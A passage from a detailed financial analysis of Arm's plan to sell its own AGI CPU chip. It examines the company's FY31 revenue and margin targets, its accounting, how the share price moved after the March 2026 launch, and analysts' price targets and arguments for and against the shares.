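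That seems achievable. Child said in March that Arm had already done much of the hiring it needed. Arm can also adjust some of its other spending. On the July call, he said costs were $27 million below guidance, mainly because engineers had made less use of tools such as cloud computing and emulation, which lets them test a chip before it is manufactured.

The split of costs between the two businesses is harder to judge. In the table, the IP business has operating costs of $3.4 billion in FY31, only slightly more than the whole company is likely to spend in FY27. Nearly all the growth in costs would therefore come from the chip business, which would spend $2.25 billion to $3.0 billion a year.

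But in May, Arm told investors that the chip business needed only dozens of extra people. It said the most expensive part of the chip to develop, the silicon that holds the cores, is essentially a CSS that the IP business has already designed. Arm will need more staff to sell several generations of chips, but probably not billions of dollars' worth. So most of the chip business's costs in FY31 must be its share of engineering that both businesses use.

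The 65% and 30% margins therefore depend partly on how Arm chooses to divide its shared costs, but the total of $11.0 billion or more does not. In Arm's filing, the company reports as a single segment and gives no separate profit for each business. If that continues, investors will be able to check the chip's revenue but not its operating margin.

The same problem affects Arm's statement in May that the chip business would make an operating profit next year. Revenue of $1 billion at a 40% gross margin would produce $400 million of gross profit, easily enough to pay a few dozen people. But if the chip business bore a share of all Arm's operating costs in proportion to its revenue, that share would be roughly $500 million, and the business would make a small loss.

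### The lower margin on the first chips

On its July call, Arm said the first AGI CPU would have a gross margin percentage in the high 30s or low 40s through FY28. An outside custom-chip company does part of the work of turning Arm's design into a finished product. Arm plans to bring some of this work in-house and expects the gross margin to reach 50% in a couple of years.

If a chip sells for $1,000 at a 40% margin, it costs Arm $600. To reach a 50% margin, Arm has to cut that cost by a sixth, to $500, or keep it at $600 and raise the price by a fifth, to $1,200.

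If Arm brought the work in-house, it would pay its own engineers instead of its partner. The engineers' salaries would mostly count as operating costs, so gross margin would rise by more than profit. Arm has not published its agreement with the partner. If the partner charges a fee for every chip, Arm could save a great deal at high volumes, because a design team costs about the same whether Arm sells one million chips or three million. Arm might save very little at the volumes it expects in FY28.

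More expensive components could lower the margin. In July, Arm was still working out how much of the recent increases it would have to pass on to customers. If the cost of a chip rose by 10% and Arm kept its price the same, a 40% margin would fall to 34%.

A low gross margin at first would reduce earnings only slightly. On $1.9 billion of chip revenue in FY28, a margin of 40% instead of 50% would cost Arm $190 million of gross profit, or about 15 cents a share. In FY31, the same 10-point shortfall would cost $1.5 billion, or about $1.20 a share.

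### How far earnings could fall short

The next table starts from the version of the plan with a 35% operating margin on chips and changes one assumption at a time. Operating costs stay at $5.65 billion throughout, although Arm would probably spend less if its revenue fell well short of the plan.

| Assumption | Operating profit | Earnings per share |
|---|---|---|
| Arm's plan | $11.75bn | $9.25 |
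| 1.14 billion shares instead of 1.08 billion | $11.75bn | $8.76 |
| Tax at 25% instead of 15% | $11.75bn | $8.16 |
| Chip gross margin of 40% | $10.25bn | $8.07 |
| IP revenue of $7.9bn instead of $10bn | $9.7bn | $7.61 |
| Chip sales a year late, at $7.6bn | $8.05bn | $6.34 |

The higher share count assumes the number of shares keeps growing by 1.2% a year, as it did in the year to June 2026. Arm could offset this growth by buying back shares, but that would use cash.

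A one-year delay in chip sales would reduce earnings the most, because Arm would already be paying the engineers who design the later generations. It could also lower the margin, since Arm would have fewer chips to spread its design costs over. With that delay and a 40% gross margin, earnings would be about $5.70 a share if the IP business reaches $10 billion. That is well below the target but more than three times the FY26 figure.

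### What the $9 leaves out

Arm made a net profit of $566 million (52 cents a share) in July to September 2026 on its non-GAAP measure, but only $130 million (12 cents a share) under standard accounting, according to 凤凰网.

Nearly all of the difference is probably the cost of paying staff in shares. In the previous quarter, Arm's operating profit was $531 million on the non-GAAP measure and $91 million under standard accounting, a gap of $440 million. Its filing for that quarter lists $343 million of share-based pay and $98 million of employer taxes on it, a total of $441 million. Research is the area most affected. In July to September, Arm's research costs were $857 million under standard accounting and $547 million on the non-GAAP measure, which excludes more than a third of the total.

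Companies often exclude share-based pay because granting shares uses no cash. It is still a real cost, since Arm's engineers would presumably want higher salaries without it. Arm also spends cash on employer taxes, and when staff receive their shares, it keeps some of them and pays the employees' tax bills in return. These payments came to $278 million in April to June. They limit growth in the number of shares, much as a buyback would, but do not reduce non-GAAP profit.

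The cost of share-based pay is likely to rise. In April to June, Arm granted staff 11 million share awards worth an average of $208 each, or about $2.3 billion. At the end of June, it had $3.6 billion of share-based pay that it had not yet counted as an expense. Arm also granted Haas a special award of 425,000 shares, subject to shareholder approval. The award depends on Arm's market value reaching certain levels by 31 March 2031, the end of FY31, and not directly on the revenue or profit targets.

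Arm currently leaves about $1.75 billion a year of costs out of its non-GAAP earnings. If those costs stayed at that level, FY31 earnings under standard accounting would be about $1.40 a share lower than the non-GAAP figure. If they grew by 15% a year, like Arm's other costs, the difference would be about $2.40. Non-GAAP earnings of $9.25 a share would then be between $6.80 and $7.90 under standard accounting. The gap would be much smaller relative to profit than it is today, because Arm expects profit to grow far faster than its staff costs.

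Profit figures under standard accounting can mislead too. Net profit fell by 45% in July to September, although operating profit rose by 23%. The net profit of a year earlier had included a gain from selling a business that supplied basic building blocks for chips. Quartr's *Arm (ARM) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2025) puts net profit for that earlier quarter at $238 million and the gain at $131 million before tax. Without the gain, net profit would probably have been roughly level.

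### Stock, prepayments and faulty chips

Arm's licensing business didn't require it to hold stock, and its balance sheet at the end of June 2026 had no line for inventory. That will probably change, because a company that sells chips usually pays for them weeks or months before its customers pay.

If Arm always kept enough chips in stock for the next three months of sales, that stock would cost about $1.9 billion at FY31 volumes and a 50% margin. If sales doubled from FY30 to FY31, Arm would have to build up about half of that stock during FY30. This would not reduce profit at first, but it would use cash equal to nearly a quarter of the chip business's FY30 gross profit.

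If demand then fell, or customers waited for the next generation, Arm might have to sell the chips at a loss. Writing off a quarter of the inventory would cost about $470 million, or 37 cents a share. Arm plans to release new generations quickly, which helps it keep up with competitors but leaves less time to sell each one.

Suppliers may also want a deposit to reserve capacity. A deposit of 20% of FY31's manufacturing costs would tie up another $1.5 billion, and Arm could lose some of it if it ordered fewer chips than promised. Arm says it has committed to supply for its first $1 billion of sales, but hasn't said what it would owe if it cancelled. The only new purchase commitment in its filing for April to June is a $305 million contract for cloud computing. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how much Arm has at risk.

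Customers will also expect Arm to deal with faulty chips. Arm said in May that it would handle hardware problems and the basic software that starts up the chip, while customers would look after their own applications. Ordinary faults should not cost much, since replacing 1% of the chips sold in FY31 would cost about $75 million. A design flaw could cost far more because it would affect every chip of that version. Replacing 10% of a year's sales would cost $750 million, or about 60 cents a share, before any compensation to customers whose servers had stopped working.

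## How the share price and the analysts reacted

Arm's shares closed 16.4% higher on 25 March 2026, the day after the launch, which added about $23 billion to the company's market value. They lost nearly all of that gain within three trading days, had more than tripled by mid-June, and then fell by almost two-thirds. On 4 December they closed at about $161, 20% above their price before the launch. Most analysts recommended the shares throughout, but their price targets followed the market price so closely that they are weak evidence about FY31.

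### The move on 24 and 25 March

News reports give several figures for the rise because they describe different times of day. Arm closed at $134.96 on 24 March, down 1.4%, according to the daily prices in Stoculator's *Arm Holdings plc American Depositary Shares (ARM) NASDAQ*. Ajmera (2026) reported in *Arm jumps as new AI chip to drive billions in annual revenue* that the shares were up nearly 12% before trading opened the next morning. They opened 9.9% higher, rose as far as $166.69 and closed at $157.07.

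Arm's shares closed up 16.4%, so reports of a 15% gain are slightly too low. The 20% gain in the Reuters story by Ajmera and Babu was based on that morning's price of $162.10. At the day's high, the gain was 23.5%.

Arm had 1.059 billion shares in March, according to Fund Library's *Arm Holdings plc (ARM : NSD)*. The rise of $22.11 a share added $23.4 billion to the company's market value. Reuters put the increase at more than $29 billion, again based on the morning price. CMC Markets' *ARM Stock* (2026) calls the rise Arm's largest one-day gain since April 2025, and reports that SoftBank's shares rose 7.9% in Tokyo.

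### Why the shares rose

The forecast was probably the main cause of the jump. Citi analysts wrote that Arm's plan to make a chip had been a poorly kept secret, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Climateer Investing's *Arm jumps 13% in premarket* (2026). They thought investors were surprised that Arm had a finished server chip, the backing of companies such as Meta and OpenAI, and such a high revenue forecast. *Arm Holdings Stock Jumps 16% On New In-House Chip For AI* (Raghunath, 2026) reports that Citi also found the forecast well above even the most optimistic pre-event estimates.

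Raymond James, an American broker, upgraded the shares on the same day, and Raghunath's headline gives this as a second cause of the rise. But the upgrade was largely a response to the announcement. Arm's shares were up 12% to 13% before trading opened, so the upgrade is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

Intel and AMD each gained more than 5% during the day. If Arm would have risen 5% anyway, along with other CPU makers, its own news accounts for about $16 billion of its $23 billion gain in market value. That estimate is probably too low, because Ajmera and Babu report that Arm's forecast set off the rally. Premarket prices support their report, with Arm up about 12%, Intel 3.4% and AMD just over 1%.

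Some of the good news may have lifted the share price before the launch. Between 13 and 24 March the shares rose 16.6%, from $115.75 to $134.96, slightly more than on the day after the launch. Nvidia had presented its own CPU earlier that month, which drew attention to the CPU market, and HSBC raised its rating on Arm from "reduce" to "buy". CMC Markets dates the HSBC upgrade to the days after the launch, but it was probably earlier. Investing.com's *Arm Holdings ADR (ARM)* already listed HSBC's $205 as the highest price target on 25 March, before its summary included the $210 target that Jefferies published that day.

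If investors bought in mid-March because they expected a chip, the jump on 25 March understates how much they valued it. From 13 March to the close on 25 March, Arm's market value rose by $44 billion. Nobody can say how much of the $20 billion gained before the jump was due to rumours about the chip.

### What $15 billion of chip sales would be worth

A simple valuation puts the $23 billion in context. At Child's minimum margin, the AGI CPU business would make an operating profit of $4.5 billion in FY31. Tax at 15% would leave $3.8 billion. If investors then paid 25 times that, the business would be worth about $96 billion in March 2031.

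That money is five years away and uncertain, so investors in March 2026 would have paid less for it. At a discount rate of 12%, meaning that they want to earn 12% a year for waiting and taking the risk, the business was worth about $54 billion:

4.5 × 0.85 × 25 ÷ 1.12⁵ ≈ 54

The multiple of 25 is close to what investors paid for established chip companies in 2026. AMD traded at 27 times expected earnings in March. *Wall Street May Be Underestimating Arm's AI Opportunity* (Jadeja, 2026) reports that Nvidia traded at 25 times and Qualcomm at 20 times in October. The table changes one assumption at a time.

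| Assumption | Value in March 2026 | $23.4bn as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $54bn | 43% |
| Tax at 25% | $48bn | 49% |
| 15 times profit | $33bn | 72% |
| 35 times profit | $76bn | 31% |
| Discount rate of 10% | $59bn | 39% |
| Discount rate of 15% | $48bn | 49% |
| Operating margin of 35% | $63bn | 37% |
| Gross margin of 40%, so operating profit of $3.0bn | $36bn | 65% |
| $15bn of sales reached a year late | $48bn | 48% |
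| Half the sales at the same margin | $27bn | 86% |

The multiple matters more than the tax rate, the discount rate or a year's delay, and it depends mostly on what investors expect after FY31. They might pay 35 times profit if chip sales are still growing quickly by then, but 15 times is more likely if the CPU shortage has ended and prices are falling. Arm has published no forecast for those years.

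If the gross margin never rose above the roughly 40% that Arm expects on its first chips, the business would be worth a third less than in the starting case. It would also be worth a third less if investors counted stock-based compensation as a cost. That compensation could reach about $3 billion a year by FY31, and charging half of it to the chip business would also reduce the $4.5 billion to $3.0 billion.

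### What one day's trading can show

If the chip business were worth $54 billion on success and nothing on failure, the jump would match a rise of 43 percentage points in the probability of success. That figure is likely too high, because investors seem to value Arm more highly than the starting case implies. On the same assumptions, the IP business would be worth about $78 billion if it met its own FY31 target, but investors already valued the company at $143 billion on 24 March.

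Investors may have been counting on some chip income before the launch, or they may use a higher multiple than 25. If the whole $143 billion was for the IP business, they were paying the equivalent of 46 times its FY31 profit. At that multiple, a successful chip business would be worth about $99 billion, and the jump would match a rise of only 24 percentage points in the odds of success. The odds implied by the $23 billion jump therefore depend heavily on the multiple, which nobody can observe.

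A 12% discount rate also includes some allowance for failure. Multiplying the result by a probability therefore counts part of the risk twice.

The jump shows that the announcement pleasantly surprised investors. In the eleven trading days up to the launch, Arm's closing price had moved up or down by an average of about 2.4% a day, so a 16.4% rise on nearly three times the previous day's trading volume was clearly not an ordinary fluctuation.

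The jump on 25 March is weak evidence about whether Arm will earn $15 billion in FY31, because buyers had Arm's own presentation to go on and no independent information about orders five years ahead. By 30 March the shares had fallen back to $136.96 and only about $2 billion of the added value was left, although Arm had not changed its forecast in those three trading days. The shares rose 10.5% the next day.

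Few of Arm's shares trade. SoftBank owns almost 90% of the company, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Taps Arm CEO for Bigger Role in Masa's Pivot to Chips* (2026), though later reports put its stake at about 86%. At 86%, other investors hold around 150 million shares, and 29 million shares changed hands on 25 March. The $23 billion gain in market value comes from applying the price of those trades to all of Arm's shares. Investors other than SoftBank gained about $3 billion of that.

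### From the launch to December

The table shows Arm's share price from before the launch to early December. The last column gives the multiple of Arm's $9-a-share target at which the shares would have to trade by March 2031 for a buyer at each price to earn 12% a year. The July, August and October figures are prices quoted at the time and may not be closing prices.

| 2026 | Share price | Compared with 24 March | Multiple of $9 needed |
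|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | $115.75 | –14% | 23 |
| 24 March | $134.96 | – | 26 |
| 25 March | $157.07 | +16% | 31 |
| 30 March | $136.96 | +1% | 27 |
| 7 May | $213.31 | +58% | 41 |
| 10 June | $307.43 | +128% | 59 |
| 18 June | $439.46 | +226% | 84 |
| Late July | $224.89 | +67% | 42 |
| August | $250.72 | +86% | 47 |
| 8 October | $302.56 | +124% | 56 |
| 13 November | $190.53 | +41% | 35 |
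| 20 November | $152.20 | +13% | 28 |
| 4 December | about $161 | +20% | 29 |

Arm's share price peaked in June. ProfitBridge's *ARM Holdings* gives $439.46 on 18 June as the highest close up to then, and the highest intraday price was $452.70. The shares had closed at $307.43 on 10 June, according to Schwab's *Interactive Charts*, so they gained 43% in six trading days.

Between the launch and that peak, Arm's market value rose by more than $320 billion, about six times what the chip business would have been worth in the starting case. The $15 billion forecast did not change. Banks and chip companies were raising their estimates of the CPU market in those months, which can justify part of the increase. But a buyer on 18 June who wanted a return of 12% a year needed either the shares to trade at 84 times earnings in 2031 or profits to be far above $9 a share.

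By October the shares had recovered from a steep fall in the summer. On 8 October they were up 177% since the start of the year, by Jadeja's calculation, but a third below their peak. One of the largest gains during the recovery came on 21 September. Insider Monkey's *Arm Holdings (ARM) Soars 17% on Ambitious $2B Revenue Goal* reports that the shares rose as much as 16.8% that day, to $322. At that price, the goal of $2 billion over two years had added about $49 billion to Arm's market value, compared with the $34 billion that the forecast of $15 billion a year had added at the highest point on 25 March. The September gain was larger mostly because the shares were about twice as expensive by then, so the same percentage rise was worth more in dollars.

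Arm has published results three times since the launch, and the shares fell each time even though the news about the AGI CPU was good. When Arm published its May results, demand for the chip had doubled to more than $2 billion, but the shares lost 10% the next day, after gaining nearly 14% the day before. In July they fell because Arm lowered its forecast for royalty growth, according to Telecompaper's *Arm posts record Q1 as AI data centre demand offsets smartphone weakness*.

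In November, Arm raised its expected revenue from the chip to as much as $2 billion. Its shares fell about 3.5% in late trading on 4 November. Stock Analysis' *Arm Holdings plc (ARM)* lists a headline reporting a 12% fall the next day because of weak phone royalties. The fall was also partly due to a sharp drop in chip shares that day, after the Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections and investors feared that this would slow the building of data centres.

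On 20 November, Arm's shares fell another 14% to close at $152.20, below their price on the day after the launch. AktienCheck's *Arm Aktie* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to a chip industry sell-off. It also mentions worries about SoftBank's finances and about who would run Arm, after reports that Nvidia had approached Haas. Haas has since extended his contract to 2033.

The fall of 10.15% on 4 December also had several causes. Baarz (2026), in *Arm Aktie*, names a critical report by a short seller (an investor who profits if the share price falls), a report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, and news that Nvidia would file its quarterly report late. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026) reports that Oracle fell 9.4% on the same day and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 12.2%. Arm's fall was similar, so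 the short seller's report may have added little.

### Ratings and price targets

A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share will be worth at a future date, usually twelve months away. "Overweight" is some banks' term for a buy rating. The March entries in the table come mainly from Investing.com, the July entries from Google's summary of analyst ratings, and the November entries from AktienCheck.

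| Date | Firm and analyst | Rating | Price target |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Goldman Sachs, Jim Schneider | Lowered to sell | – |
| March 2026, probably before the launch | HSBC, Frank Lee | Raised from reduce to buy | $90 to $205 |
| 25 March | Barclays | Buy | $165 to $200 |
| 25 March | Jefferies | Buy | $170 to $210 |
| 25 March | Bank of America | Hold | $140 to $155 |
| 25 March | Morgan Stanley | Buy | $135 |
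| 21 July | Susquehanna, Christopher Rolland | Buy | $320 |
| 22 July | Wells Fargo, Joseph Quatrochi | Buy | $350 |
| November, after the results | Barclays | Overweight | $360 to $325 |
| November, after the results | TD Cowen | Buy | $350 to $250 |
| November, after the results | Piper Sandler | Overweight | $320 to $270 |
| November, after the results | Goldman Sachs | Sell | $160 |

Arm had 26 buy, 11 hold and 2 sell ratings from analysts on 25 March. By the end of that day, its shares had passed the analysts' average target of $151.86. In mid-November, 28 of 43 analysts recommended buying and one recommended selling, according to *Arm Could Become a Much Bigger AI Winner by 2030* (Jadeja, 2026).

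The targets changed far more than the ratings. Barclays raised its target from $165 before the launch to $360 by the autumn, and Jefferies raised its target from $170 to $320 by July (Scott, 2026, *Jefferies Boosts Arm Holdings*). The average target was $331 in late July, $301 in August, $291 in early October, $273 in mid-November and $267 on 4 December. Although these averages cover different groups of analysts, it is clear enough that targets more than doubled after the share price had risen and came down slowly after it had fallen.

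Arm's forecast for FY31 was the same in July as in March. In the meantime, analysts had learned that demand for the chip was growing and that forecasts for the whole market had risen. Those facts could support somewhat higher targets, but it is harder to see how they could justify more than twice the price. On 4 December the average target was 65% above the share price, but that gap was mostly due to how recently the shares had fallen and is not a good reason to expect a 65% rise.

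### How much of the $15 billion analysts counted

Analysts' forecasts for the next year or two include very little income from the chip. In December 2025, before the launch, their average forecast for FY27 earnings was $2.27 a share, according to Twelve Data's *Arm Holdings plc American Depositary Receipt*. A year later, Stock Analysis showed Arm trading at about 70 times expected earnings, which implies $2.32 a share. The two figures may not cover exactly the same months, but expected profits barely changed over the year, while the share price quadrupled and then fell by almost two-thirds.

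This makes sense, since Arm itself expects most of the early chip revenue in FY28, at a low margin. It also means that investors who pay for the chip business are paying for years that few published forecasts cover.

The changes in price targets on 25 March give a rough idea of how much of the $15 billion analysts believed. Jefferies raised its target by $40 a share, or $42 billion for the whole company. Barclays raised its target by the equivalent of $37 billion and Bank of America by $16 billion. In the starting case, the chip business would be worth about $61 billion in March 2027, the date of these targets.

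| Firm | Added to its valuation of Arm | Share of $61bn | Equivalent FY31 chip revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferies | $42bn | 70% | about $10bn |
| Barclays | $37bn | 61% | about $9bn |
| Bank of America | $16bn | 26% | about $4bn |

The true figures are more likely to be lower than higher. Arm also announced a $10 billion target for its IP business that day, which may be part of why the banks raised their targets. If the banks value chip profits at more than 25 times, less chip revenue would explain the same increase. Even the most optimistic of the three banks apparently left out a third of Arm's chip revenue target.

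Citi only calculated the profit implied by Arm's full $15 billion figure. HSBC predicted that server processors would overtake smartphones as Arm's largest source of revenue in FY29. That could happen with much less revenue than Arm plans. Phones brought in about $1.1 billion of royalties in FY26 and would bring in around $1.4 billion in FY29 if they grew by 7% a year. Data centre royalties could reach about $1.5 billion by then if they grow by 50% a year, before counting any revenue from the AGI CPU.

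### The case for the shares

Citi made the simplest argument for buying the shares. At a gross margin of 50%, chip sales of $15 billion would add $7.5 billion of gross profit and about $5 billion of operating profit. Arm's overall margin would fall, which often worries investors in licensing companies, but Citi argued that shareholders should care about the extra profit and cash instead. Citi's point about profit is sound. Arm's non-GAAP operating profit was $638 million in the quarter to September 2026, or about $2.6 billion at an annual rate, so another $5 billion a year would roughly triple it.

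However, the argument takes the $15 billion as given, and most of the uncertainty is in that figure. It also assumes that Arm's licensees will keep paying royalties at the same rate while Arm competes with some of them.

Frank Lee of HSBC emphasised Arm's older business. He argued that Arm was changing from a designer that depended on smartphones into a major beneficiary of AI servers, and that the market had not yet recognised this. His case is safer than Citi's because Arm collects royalties on the processors of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, whether or not its own chip sells. Data centre royalties have since doubled in a year. His argument depends on heavy spending on AI data centres continuing, and the sell-offs in November and December show how quickly investors can come to doubt that it will.

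Seaport Research Partners called the chip "risky, but a highly compelling opportunity". An investor can agree and still think Arm will probably miss its target. If Arm reached only half of its $15 billion revenue target at the planned margin, the chip business would have been worth $27 billion in March, more than Arm's market value rose on 25 March.

The most optimistic valuations also assume that the shares stay very expensive. Jadeja's bull case in October was $428, assuming that Arm becomes the standard CPU for AI systems and its chip margin rises towards 50%. She calculated that the shares could reach $500 by 2030 with expected earnings of about $5.31 a share, well below the $9 planned for FY31, but only if they still traded at about 94 times expected earnings. At 25 times the full $9, the share price in March 2031 would be $225.

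The price was below her bear case of $226 by mid-November, within six weeks of an article that gave its central estimate a 90% confidence level.

### The case against the shares

Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs downgraded Arm to sell in December 2025, three months before the launch. According to AllMind's *Why Arm Holdings Plunged Nearly 20% in December*, his reasons were that Arm had limited ability to profit from the AI boom and that the change in its business model was risky. The first reason looks weaker now that data centre royalties have doubled and Arm has orders for its own chip. The second still applies because Arm has yet to make a commercial delivery.

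Goldman kept its sell rating and its $160 target after the November results. 羅 reports that the bank thought the royalty shortfall partly offset the strong licence revenue, and expected the shares to move sideways. It wanted to see more chip supply, a phone market recovery and the outlook for royalties. All three concern the next year or so rather than FY31.

Goldman's target of $160 is consistent with Arm meeting its plan. If the shares reached $160 in November 2027 and then returned 12% a year, they would cost about $235 in March 2031. That is 26 times the $9 of earnings per share Arm is aiming for, roughly the multiple investors were paying for AMD and Nvidia in 2026. On the same assumptions, Barclays' target of $325 would require a multiple of 53. Goldman and Barclays could therefore expect the same profits in FY31 and disagree only about how much those profits are worth.

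Goldman's target was closer to the December price than those of the other three banks that AktienCheck lists for November, but its overall record is mixed. Anyone who stayed out of the shares from the end of 2025 missed a 48% gain, even after the autumn's losses. The shares also fell steeply after the November results, largely because of an industry-wide sell-off, whereas Goldman had expected them to move sideways.

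On 3 December, Hunterbrook Media, which holds a short position in Arm, questioned whether Arm's recent growth was as good as it looked. EconoTimes' *Hunterbrook Shorts Arm Over SoftBank Revenue and R&D Costs* (2026) reports Hunterbrook's figures that business linked to SoftBank brings in about $800 million a year and that SoftBank accounted for 61% of Arm's revenue growth in the last fiscal year. That would be about $560 million of the $913 million increase. Hunterbrook also suggested that Graphcore and Ampere, two chip companies owned by SoftBank, may be paying for research that Arm would otherwise have to fund. Arm had not responded by the afternoon of 4 December, according to Baarz.

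The $800 million from SoftBank was largely known, since it matches the $200 million a quarter that Arm had already disclosed. SoftBank's share of Arm's growth is more worrying, because it means Arm's revenue from everyone else grew by only about 9% in FY26. The danger to the FY31 targets is smaller. At the growth rate Child expects, SoftBank's payments would rise from $800 million a year now to about $1.1 billion in FY31. Without them, Arm would miss its $25 billion revenue target by about 4% and its target of $9 in earnings per share by roughly 85 cents.

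The suggestion about research costs could matter more, but Hunterbrook presented it as a possibility. Every $100 million a year in research costs that Arm had to take over from Graphcore or Ampere would reduce its earnings by about 8 cents a share. An audit of the contracts between the companies would be better evidence than the share price.

Hunterbrook's last point is about SoftBank, which has borrowed about $25 billion against its Arm shares to pay for AI investments, including OpenAI. At $161 a share, its stake is worth close to $150 billion, so the loans are still well covered. But if SoftBank had to sell even 5% of Arm, the number of shares held by other investors would rise by about a third, which could push the price down a long way even if the AGI CPU were selling as planned.
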